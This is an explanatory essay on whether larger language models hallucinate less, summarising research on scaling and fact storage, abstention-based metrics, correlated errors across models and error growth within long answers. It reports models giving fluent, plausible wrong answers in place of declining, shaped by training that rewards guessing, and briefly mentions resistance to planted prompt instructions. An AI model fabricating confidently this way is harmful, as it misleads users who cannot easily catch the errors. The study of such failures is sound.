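# Do larger language models hallucinate less, or make more convincing and more similar mistakes?

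## What is meant by larger models, hallucinations and correlated errors

A large language model is a program that writes text, one fragment at a time, after training on a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. These models answer many questions correctly, but they also state falsehoods, known as hallucinations, as fluently as truths. Developers have made models much bigger, and bigger models answer more questions correctly. Researchers disagree about how many mistakes remain, how easily a reader can spot them, whether a model repeats them, and whether other models make them too. These questions affect whether it is worth paying for a bigger model, asking several models and taking the majority answer, or checking answers against an outside source.

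### What grows when a model grows

A model's size is its number of parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes parameters as numbers, set in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Many of them are weights, the strengths of the connections between the network's simple processing units. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, an algorithm runs the network over billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. Their choices at this stage affect how readily it answers with a guess or with "I don't know".

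A model's parameters also store the facts it learns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites measurements that put the capacity of these networks at roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. An institution's founding year takes about nine bits to store if there are about 500 plausible years. The model can't work out the exact year from anything else it has learned. A small model therefore has to leave out rare facts that a large one has room for. The open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) in Li's calibration range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

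Developers rarely add parameters and change nothing else. "Scale" usually means parameters together with training data and computing power. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard result from Hoffmann and colleagues that, for a given amount of computing power, the best model comes from increasing parameters and data each in proportion to the square root of that amount. A hundred times the computing power then calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the text. By that rule, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments), or 20 per parameter.

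In practice developers often train small models on far more than that, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta trained both the 8-billion and the 405-billion version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the small one and 37 for the large one. Comparing those two versions varies size and holds the amount of text fixed. Qwen 2.5 72B, however, is not only larger than Mistral 7B but was also trained on more than twice as much text, by a different company and with different methods, so if it hallucinates less, size may not be the reason.

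Post-training and release date also complicate comparisons by size. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power during use, rather than from size alone. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) describes a steady rise in ability per parameter over time. Li puts the pace at a doubling about every three and a half months. So a small recent model can match a much larger old one on many tests. Recall of obscure facts seems to be an exception. Across 100 open-weight models, Li found that release date made no measurable difference after accounting for size.

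Even there, post-training can distort estimates of size. Li estimates the size of closed models from the number of obscure facts they get right. This method gives about 892 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 236 billion for version 4.8. Li doesn't believe the model shrank, because the later versions decline to answer far more often, and a declined question earns no credit even if the model has stored the answer.

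Nobody outside the company can settle such a case, because developers of closed models seldom publish their sizes. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on disclosure, and Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic model information, which includes size. Outside estimates are imprecise. Li puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. "Size" can also mean either the total or the active parameter count for the many models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Li found that the total count predicts factual recall better.

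The effect of size is easier to isolate by comparing models of different sizes from one family, trained with the same recipe. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a test of coding requests that no correct program can satisfy, includes such a pair, the two gpt-oss models, and both have an overall hallucination rate of 46%. One pair on one test doesn't show that size is irrelevant, but it does show why a chart that mixes models from different makers and years is weak evidence about the effect of size. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) found that the hallucination rate did not fall consistently with size in its small sample, and it suggests that architecture and training data may matter as much as parameter count.

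### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call hallucinations plausible falsehoods, a definition that excludes misspellings and gibberish. For example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

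*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with known facts or cannot be verified, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the prompt or other material the model had to stick to. A wrong birthday is a factuality hallucination, while a summary that adds a claim absent from the source document is a faithfulness hallucination, even if the claim is true. Most of the dispute about model size concerns factuality.

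People who say that bigger models have a hallucination problem may mean any of four things.

They may mean that larger models err more often. *PhantomBench* (2026) gives this some support, but only for questions about concepts that don't exist. On those questions, the largest Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models did worse than some smaller models in the same families.

People who say larger models make more convincing mistakes may mean that the errors are more detailed and plausible, which is a claim about how errors look, not how many there are. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that large proprietary models failed to recognise the subject of a question much less often than small models did, but their advantage in avoiding mistakes over precise details was much smaller. A wrong detail about the right person is presumably harder to notice than an answer about the wrong person, though the benchmark did not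 test this.

Or they may mean that a model repeats its own errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it every time. To test for this, they take the model's default answer, draw 15 more with some randomness, and require all 16 to have the same meaning. The birthday answers above fail this test because they differ, so a user can expose the guess by asking again.

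Finally, they may mean that different models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both miss. On one set of four-option questions, picking wrong answers at random would produce agreement a third of the time, but the average pair agreed about 60% of the time.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A model might err rarely and be very persuasive when it does. It might also repeat a mistake that no other model makes. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which one Qwen model consistently gave the same wrong answer.

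### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. When a model can abstain, "how often does it hallucinate?" has more than one answer. Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong | 12 | 14 |
| Abstentions | 8 | 56 |
| Accuracy (right, out of all questions) | 80% | 30% |
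| Overall error rate (wrong, out of all questions) | 12% | 14% |
| Conditional hallucination rate (wrong, out of questions not answered correctly) | 12 of 20, or 60% | 14 of 70, or 20% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 68 | 16 |

Model A makes fewer mistakes than model B, even though its conditional hallucination rate is three times as high. This is because A seldom lacks the right answer, though it mostly guesses when it does. B lacks the right answer most of the time, but in those cases it usually responds "I don't know".

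Many sources, including *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), call the conditional rate simply the "hallucination rate", so A's 60% can be misread as the share of its answers that are wrong. That share is about 13% for A (12 of 92 answers) and about 32% for B (14 of 44). The two conditional rates also cover different questions. B's covers the 70 that B didn't answer correctly, and A answered at least 50 of those correctly. A's covers only the 20 that A didn't answer correctly, which are probably harder. On this set of questions A is the better choice however harmful a wrong answer is, because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

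The conditional rate measures how a model behaves when it does not know the answer. If both models were given 100 new questions that neither could answer, and their rates stayed the same, A would produce 60 falsehoods and B 20. The overall error rate matters more for a user with ordinary questions, but a user who works mostly with obscure ones has reason to look at the conditional rate as well.

Both models are realistic. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, gives Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per 100. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters has a conditional rate of 8%.

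A model that abstained on every question would get a net score of zero, and Jackson and colleagues note that this would have put it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Net score also treats the harm from a wrong answer as equal to the benefit of a right one, which is hard to defend for questions about drug doses, for example.

Whether a model can abstain sensibly depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 90 are correct. A user or developer can set a confidence threshold below which the model abstains. A threshold can't separate true answers from false ones if the model is equally confident in both.

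### Why shared errors survive a vote

Suppose three models each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each gets 100 wrong, and the majority answer is used. If their errors are independent, a mistake by one model doesn't make the others more likely to miss the same question. The majority answer is wrong only when at least two models miss the same question, which happens 28 times on average. Of the 300 individual mistakes, about 243 are outvoted by two correct answers. If all three models instead miss the same 100 questions, the majority answer is wrong on all 100, and the second and third models add cost without improving accuracy.

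The same difficulty arises when one model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim, so that neither flags it. If one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, independent errors would produce false agreement on 0.5% of them. If the first model also accepts every false claim the second accepts, the figure is 5%. Pairs of models with identical accuracy can therefore differ tenfold in how many falsehoods they miss, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the difference.

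Error correlation is the degree to which two models err on the same questions beyond what chance and their accuracies predict. Forecast errors have a size and a direction, so researchers correlate them directly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among three models' forecasts, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

Models can all miss the same question yet give different wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles. No title had a majority, and a user who compared the answers would have reason to doubt them. A popular misconception is more dangerous because it can lead many models to give the same wrong answer.

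In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Some of that gap may come from weaker models outvoting the best one, which can happen without much correlation. The all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model in the group misses, was only 1.6%, so at least one model nearly always had the right answer, even though the vote often failed to select it.

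The effective number of votes summarises such losses as the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the correlated group. Gorbett and colleagues cite a result by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models, acting as judges, carried about as much information as two independent judges. An external check is the alternative to adding voters. It tests an answer against something other than a language model's judgement, such as a database, a program run, a proof checker or a measurement. A database can also be wrong, but its errors have no particular tendency to coincide with the models' errors.

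### Four views

There are four views in this debate, and a person could hold more than one. The first is that larger models hallucinate less because they store more facts and so need to guess less often. The second is that larger models are more convincing when they are wrong, so people catch a smaller share of their errors. The third is that training incentives matter more than size, since models learn to guess when the tests that developers optimise for give no credit for "I don't know". The fourth is that capable models increasingly make the same mistakes, which makes one model a poor check on another.

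## The view that larger models hallucinate less

The argument that larger models hallucinate less is based on the idea that a hallucinated fact is usually a guess, made because the model hasn't stored the answer. On this view, storing more facts is enough to make larger models hallucinate less, even if they are no more honest or cautious.

### Rare facts come last

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on controlled sets of simple facts, such as a country and its capital, and found that they can store two bits per parameter, the low end of the usual range for storage capacity. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

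Models of that size still miss much of what is in Wikipedia, partly because ordinary text repeats some facts far more often than others. Each time a fact appears, training shifts the weights slightly towards reproducing it. Text about Norway often names Oslo as the capital, while the founding year of a small town may appear only a handful of times among trillions of words, and everything else the model is learning competes for the same weights. Models therefore learn rare facts last. Li cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a free database of structured facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

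*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) measured the effect in BLOOM, a family of open models. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size added about the same number of points. But on that trend, matching human accuracy would take more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, roughly 200,000 times Li's estimate for GPT-5.5.

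In Li's own test of models up to mid-2026, accuracy followed the same straight line across 93 open-weight models, rising about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The gain depended heavily on how obscure the questions were.

| Tier | Example question | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the capital of Norway? | 7 |
| 2 | Who composed the *Enigma Variations*? | 14 |
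| 3 | When was the Battle of Hastings? | 28 |
| 4 | What is the computer scientist Peter Druschel's field? | 30 |
| 5 | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? | 22 |
| 6 | What is the computer scientist Jeffrey Helt's field? | 8 |
| 7 | Which country is Tadekho Hill in? | 2 |

Small models can already recall the facts in the top rows, but even very large open models recall few of those at the bottom. The best models of any kind score 22–28% in tier 7, and Li attributes part of that to lucky guesses. A bigger model therefore helps little with everyday questions but a lot with somewhat specialised ones. Under the Hoffmann rule, each tenfold increase in model size requires about a hundred times the computing power.

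Li's method favours the conclusion. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into tiers, and dropped about 15% of the candidates because a larger model missed a question that a smaller one got right. Many of those questions probably were ambiguous, as Li assumes, but the rule also removes any real cases of a smaller model outperforming a larger one. Results are similar on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that did not go through Li's filter. Size accounts for 90% of the variation in scores there, though among only ten models.

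Two outside researchers also reran Li's analysis, in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong, and found that the code scored small models more generously than the paper described. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of the top closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and revised the paper, but the size estimates for closed models still deserve little trust. Li's more relevant finding, that release date makes no difference to recall at a given model size, held in every check they ran.

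### Wrong subjects and wrong details

Storing more facts should reduce some mistakes more than others, and *KGHaluBench* separates two kinds. It picks a random Wikidata entry, such as the actor Robin Williams, and prompts the model for a 200-word overview that includes three specified facts, for instance occupation, place of birth and children. Software first compares the answer with the subject's Wikipedia description to check that the model is describing the right subject. If so, it checks the three facts one by one. The first check agreed with human judges 79% of the time and the second 88%.

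Among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, 54.75% of attempted answers failed the first check because they were wrong about the subject. Among large proprietary models, 11.91% did, roughly a fifth of that rate. Errors of detail fell only by roughly half, from about 52% of the facts checked to about 27%.

The two Llama 3.1 models are a fairer test of size because they were trained on equal amounts of text. The rates in *KGHaluBench* work out as follows for 100 questions.

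| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 31 | 38 |
| Described the wrong subject | 30 | 7 |
| Described the right subject | 39 | 55 |
| Details wrong or missing, when the subject was right | 52% | 27% |

The larger model did better on both kinds of error, and it also declined more often. The comparison of details probably understates its advantage, because the benchmark checks details only in answers about the right subject. That left 55 subjects for the 405B model and 39 for the 8B model, and the 8B model's 39 were presumably better known. The benchmark also counts missing details as wrong, so some of these "hallucinations" are omissions.

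Even so, it makes sense for details to lag, because fewer documents include them. Thousands of documents may name a famous bridge, but few of them give its opening year. Li found that models recalled the names of prominent places and institutions 73% of the time but their founding years only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. The detail itself has to appear often enough for a model to learn it, and the fame of its subject doesn't help much. Founding years are also easy to make up, because any plausible four-digit number will do. Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of Li's questions about years and to under 1% of those about capitals.

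The large models' remaining errors are mostly isolated. The share of responses with two or three wrong facts fell from 53% to 19%, but about 40% of their responses still had exactly one. That is a big improvement for someone who wants to know roughly who a person was, but a smaller one for someone who needs the date of birth.

Size also fails to predict some individual results. Qwen2.5 72B described the wrong subject in 55% of its attempts, no better than the small models, while Llama 3.3 70B, at almost the same size, did so in 27%. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, compared three sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3, from 3.8 to 13 billion parameters. Hallucinations fell from 65% to 54% of answers on one set of questions, fell from 69% to 60% and then rose to 64% on another, and barely changed on a third. This range of sizes may be too narrow to show the effect of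 scale, since Li's trend would predict an improvement of only eight or nine points across it, which differences in training or in the questions could easily hide.

### A test in which researchers knew every fact

It is hard to tell why an ordinary language model got something wrong. The fact may never have been in the training text, the text may have contained an error, or the text may have included the right answer without the model learning it. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch on only a list of known facts. Each entry had a subject, a relation and an object, for example an album, "track" and the name of a song. The researchers then gave each model a subject and a relation and had it fill in the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched none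 of the objects listed for that pair.

For a fixed list of facts, larger models hallucinated less, and so did models that had gone through the list more times. Models of the same size hallucinated more when trained on a longer list for the same number of passes, as one would expect if capacity limits them. Ordinary training doesn't usually show this increase, probably because ordinary text repeats the same facts in different words, so more text also means more repetition.

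Models needed 20 or more passes through the data to get close to their lowest error rate, whereas developers at the time typically made one or a few. Even then, the largest model, trained on the smallest list of facts, got about 5% of them wrong. Reaching that level took a model about ten times larger than the Hoffmann rule recommends, and about ten times the computing power. Making the model always choose its most likely answer cut the rate to about 1.5%, but it then listed fewer of the correct answers where there were several, such as a paper's authors. Many passes also tended to make models worse on facts they hadn't seen.

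Hron and colleagues then trained detectors to spot the remaining hallucinations, and reported that larger models' mistakes were harder to detect. This result is weaker than it looks because their score, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how often the model hallucinates, though they treated it as independent. A detector that flags answers at random scores about 0.5 when half the answers are false and about 0.05 when one in twenty is. Larger models made fewer errors, so the score would tend to fall even if each error were just as easy to spot. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) tested 25 models with a measure that doesn't depend on the hallucination rate, and found that detection from a model's internal signals improved with size.

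The experiment is two years old, and its largest model had only 1.6 billion parameters. Li found the same link between size and stored facts in open models a thousand times larger. More recent research has also changed our understanding by examining whether facts that seem to be missing from a model really are.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to that fact and having it supply the missing name or date. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking questions without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, a model might correctly answer where Oasis played its first show but be unable to name the band whose first show was at the Boardwalk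 club.

The storage results strongly favor larger models. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts stored rose from 15% at 1 billion parameters to 77% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98%, yet they couldn't directly recall 26–34% of the facts. Recall was weakest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages but could directly recall only 63% of those, compared with 85% for popular pages.

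Part of this gap arises because the recall test was stricter. A model had to answer all four questions correctly to pass it, but could pass the storage test by succeeding at either of two tasks. But even on questions that ran in the same direction as the Wikipedia text, GPT-5 recalled only 83% of the facts it had stored.

Letting the leading models write out intermediate reasoning before answering cut their recall failures considerably, to 11–12% of facts. Li found a much smaller average benefit, about two points across 30 pairs of models, and none on the most obscure questions. The two results are consistent if reasoning helps a model find a fact it has stored but can't supply one it never learned. Li's hardest questions are far more obscure than anything on an average Wikipedia page.

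That also limits what we can conclude from the 95–98% figure. The leading models already store nearly all facts prominent enough for Wikipedia, so making them bigger would add little there. They are still far from storing all the facts about less prominent people, places and papers, and size still helps with those.

Neither Google group presents scale as a complete solution. Hron and colleagues suggest that letting a model look facts up may be more efficient than making it large enough to remember them. Calderon and colleagues expect future gains to come less from scaling and more from better use of the knowledge models already store. At most, these laboratory results support the claim that scale removes a large share of factual errors, at a high and rising cost.

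### What more parameters can't supply

No model can store a fact that was never in its training data. In Hron and colleagues' experiment, models of every size had a hallucination rate of at least 50% on facts held back from training. They could work out some of these facts from related entries, but not others, such as the name of an album track.

Recent events are the most common example. The version of GPT-5 in *KGHaluBench* was released in August 2025, but its training data ends in October 2024, so it lacked about ten months of news at release. A model ten times the size with the same cut-off would lack the same ten months. Private records, such as a company's sales or a patient's test results, are also missing from the training data, so a larger model can't know them either unless someone puts them in the prompt.

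The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are better at detecting such gaps. In *Refusing the Impossible*, hallucinations on theoretically impossible programming tasks fell from 84% in the smallest group of models to 32% in the largest, but the largest models still complied with 85% of requests involving invented software packages. Training can also greatly change how a model responds to a gap. On Li's harder questions, the conditional hallucination rate was 98–99% for GPT-4.1 and its mini version, but only 3–4% for the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.

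Errors can also compound in long answers, because a model continues from its own text and one wrong guess can lead to others. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that scaling narrowed the knowledge gap by up to seven times, while the loss of accuracy within long answers grew by up to 39 times. If that loss was very small to begin with, it may still be small after growing 39 times. But most of the evidence that larger models hallucinate less comes from short questions with a single answer, and it may not apply to a ten-page report.

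## The view that larger models are more convincing when they are wrong

People who hold this view can accept that larger models make fewer mistakes, but they worry that users catch a smaller share of those mistakes. Suppose a small model gets 30 of 100 answers wrong and its user misses a fifth of the errors. The user then believes six false answers. If a larger model gets 12 wrong and the user misses half, the user still believes six. A larger model therefore leaves people with more false beliefs only if the share of errors they miss rises by a larger factor than the number of errors falls.

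### Falsehoods that people already believe

Some of the earliest evidence came from questions that people often get wrong. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. In the GPT-Neo/J family, for example, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

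When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass reflecting light. The largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people often write that broken mirrors bring bad luck, so a model that predicts text better is more likely to repeat the claim. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood. They distinguish it from errors like a wrong multiplication, which a model makes because it hasn't learned its training data well enough. Larger models should make fewer of those errors. An imitative falsehood is also hard to catch, because the reader may already believe it.

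The test may have been unfair to large models for two reasons. First, the researchers tried many of the questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently got right. But they didn't do this with GPT-Neo/J, which showed the same decline. Second, they counted "No comment" and true but irrelevant answers as truthful, which helps small models that give uninformative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, although no model did much better than guessing.

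In the most useful check, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these control questions, so the misconceptions, rather than the wording of the questions, seem to have caused the decline.

### Trends that reversed

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find more tasks on which larger models do worse. Eleven of the 99 submissions won prizes. In one winning task, the prompt redefines a familiar symbol, for instance by setting π to 462, and then asks a question that depends on the new value. Larger models were more likely to use the value they had learned in training.

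In another task, models must round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, choosing between 94000 and 93786.33. Small models guessed at random. In most families, larger models did much worse than random, because they had learned to round to two decimal places and did that instead. This kind of error is convincing because the model rounds correctly and is wrong only about which kind of rounding to do.

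However, most of the winning tasks have little to do with false facts. McKenzie and colleagues also withheld the contest's top prizes, partly because many of the tasks didn't show that the failure would matter in practice.

Many of the trends also didn't continue in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept falling on four. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on those four.

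Wei and colleagues suggest that a medium-sized model has learned an easier rival task, like rounding to decimal places, and that only a larger model can ignore it and do what the prompt asks. They call this speculative. They also point out that the largest model often did no better than the smallest, so improvement with size doesn't mean the problem is solved. Performance can also improve with size and then get worse, as McKenzie and colleagues found for resistance to instructions planted in a prompt.

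The trend on *TruthfulQA* has reversed, as it has on most of the contest's tasks. The most capable models now often get the highest scores, and larger models tend to do better even before post-training. Post-training also helps, since chat models score well above pre-trained models of similar general ability. The benchmark is therefore no longer good evidence that larger models state more falsehoods, though it still shows how a model can learn an error that its readers share.

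### From avoiding questions to answering them wrongly

The best-known case for this view is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a paper in *Nature*. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and transformations of information such as rewriting a date. They sorted the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and avoidance, and compared the models' results with how difficult people found each task.

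Models did worse on tasks that people find hard, but they also made mistakes on easy ones. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (2024), a press release about the study, co-author Yael Moros-Daval says there is no "safe zone" in which users can trust a model completely. The newer models had improved mainly on hard tasks. Someone who watches a model solve a difficult problem will naturally assume it can solve a simple one, and may not check its answer.

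The study also found that early models often avoided questions, while larger and more heavily tuned models much more often gave plausible wrong answers. Unlike people, the models did not become more likely to decline as questions got harder. "And that means more correct, but also more incorrect," co-author José Hernández-Orallo told *Nature*, as quoted in Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*.

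A model can give more correct answers and more wrong ones than its predecessor if it avoids fewer questions. Suppose an early model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and avoids 60, and its successor answers 65 correctly, gets 30 wrong and avoids five. The successor's accuracy has more than doubled, but its error rate across all questions has tripled. Users also get fewer evasive replies, from which they could at least tell that they needed to look elsewhere.

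Zhou and colleagues then asked people to judge whether answers were right, with the option of saying they weren't sure. Participants misjudged answers 10–40% of the time, according to Futurism. They could tell which tasks were difficult but still often accepted wrong answers to them. This is direct evidence that people miss many errors when they check answers, but it doesn't show that they miss a larger share of the errors made by larger models. Showing that would require comparing the share of errors people missed for each size of model.

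The study also can't separate the effects of size and tuning, because GPT-4 differs from the first GPT-3 in both. Li's results for GPT-5 mini show how much training alone can change a model's abstention rate. The shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly is therefore probably better evidence of how developers trained these models than of the effect of size.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected reactions from four outside experts. They generally found the work careful or unsurprising, but three raised limitations. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia pointed out that the people judging the answers were not experts in the subjects. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, at the same university, thought that anagrams, addition and geography questions were unusually hard for language models and not what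 most people use them for. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that *Nature* received the paper in June 2023 and that the models it tested were out of date by publication.

Haya also tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers, and found that it did significantly better on the ones GPT-4 had failed. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues responded to the same concern with a document of examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and concluded that the problems persisted. In one example, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On one very hard task, o1-mini worked for 103 seconds and then answered wrongly instead of giving up.

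Haya's view and the study's findings can both be right, because a model can improve greatly and still sometimes fail on easy tasks. The document describes its examples as anecdotal, and the researchers picked the tasks for declining from the hardest 1%. Neither exercise measured how often these newer models make such errors, and all the models are now about two years old.

### What happens over the course of a long answer

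Zhou and colleagues' tasks have short answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a July 2026 preprint, Kushal Chakrabarti looked at longer answers and asked whether a model becomes less accurate as it writes. The preprint's title is a much stronger claim than anything in the *Nature* paper.

The study used open models with up to 32 billion parameters from three families, Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3. Each model answered three sets of prompts. The FActScore prompts are requests for biographies, the LongFact++ prompts cover a broad range of topics, and the WildHallucinations prompts are about people and things that came up in real conversations with chatbots. A Claude model split each answer into factual claims and marked each one as supported or unsupported. It searched the web for evidence on the first two sets and used a fixed collection of web pages for the third.

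Chakrabarti then fitted a statistical model that relates the chance that a claim is unsupported to its position in the answer. The model gives an error rate at the start and a relative increase by the end. The approximate rates for Qwen3 below are the product of the two.

| Qwen3 model | LongFact++, start to end | FActScore, start to end | WildHallucinations, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% to 72% | 97% to 99% | 89% to 92% |
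| 1.7B | 38% to 57% | 90% to 95% | 66% to 88% |
| 4B | 27% to 49% | 67% to 92% | 59% to 82% |
| 8B | 21% to 42% | 42% to 69% | 50% to 87% |
| 14B | 19% to 34% | 16% to 36% | 54% to 70% |
| 32B | 11% to 28% | 14% to 45% | 45% to 85% |

On LongFact++, the largest model's error rate rises by 153% from the start of an answer to the end, while the smallest model's rises by 14%. In this sense, reliability gets worse with scale. But the largest model makes fewer errors at the end of its answers than the smallest does at the start. Each step up in size lowers the error rate at both the start and the end, and the same is true of OLMo and Llama on this set of prompts.

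The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in this loss of accuracy, comes from FActScore, where the relative increase in error rate is 5.8% for the 1.7B model and 229.6% for the 32B model. But the 1.7B model starts with 90% of its claims unsupported, so its error rate can't rise by more than 11% before every claim is unsupported. The 32B model starts at 14%, so its error rate can rise much further. In percentage points, the increases are about 5 and 32, a sixfold difference.

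Odds avoid most of this problem because they have no upper limit. On LongFact++, the odds that a claim is unsupported grow about 1.5 times over an answer for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 3.1 times for the largest. Larger models therefore still seem to lose accuracy faster there, though by a smaller margin. On the biographies, however, the odds grow less for the larger OLMo model than for the smaller one, and less for the 8B Llama model than for the 1B one.

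By the end of an answer, Qwen3-32B does worse than the 14B model on both biographies and WildHallucinations, and it makes slightly more unsupported claims overall on both. The biography result could easily be chance, since it comes from 64 prompts with around eight facts per answer and the margins of error are wide. The WildHallucinations result is a little stronger, but it comes from only 48 subjects.

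It is also unclear why accuracy falls. A biography usually begins with the person's occupation and nationality and moves on to less familiar details. If a model starts with the details it is most likely to get right, its error rate will rise even if earlier mistakes don't cause later ones. The statistical model accounts for some answers being harder than others, but not for later claims being harder than earlier ones within an answer.

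### Whether one fabrication leads to another

Chakrabarti argues that earlier mistakes cause later ones. If a model wrongly writes in a biography that a chemist studied in Vienna, its next sentence may well name a Viennese professor.

To test this, Chakrabarti took answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and compared how often a claim was unsupported after each kind. Leaving out other answers kept subjects a model had no information about from distorting the result. For Qwen3-0.6B, the rate was 74% after a supported claim and 80% after an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.08. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 29% and 50%, a ratio of 1.71.

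Here too, the larger model makes fewer errors after both true and false claims. The ratio rises because the error rate falls faster after true claims. Measured in odds, most of the increase comes between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, with little change from there to 8B. Neighbouring claims also tend to be about the same part of a subject's life, so a gap in a model's knowledge could produce two errors in a row without the first causing the second.

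To look for a cause inside the model, Chakrabarti compared its predictions with those of a larger model, usually from the same family. For each possible next token *x*, the difference is

δ(*x*) = log *p*<sub>model</sub>(*x*) − log *p*<sub>larger</sub>(*x*).

The average of δ, weighted by the smaller model's probabilities, measures how far the smaller model departs from the larger one overall. The variance of δ, which Chakrabarti calls risk, is high when the two models roughly agree about some tokens and sharply disagree about others. The average of δ² equals the square of the average of δ plus the variance. Both the squared average and the variance shrink as Qwen3 models grow from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but the variance shrinks more slowly, so its share of the total rises from 31% to 49%.

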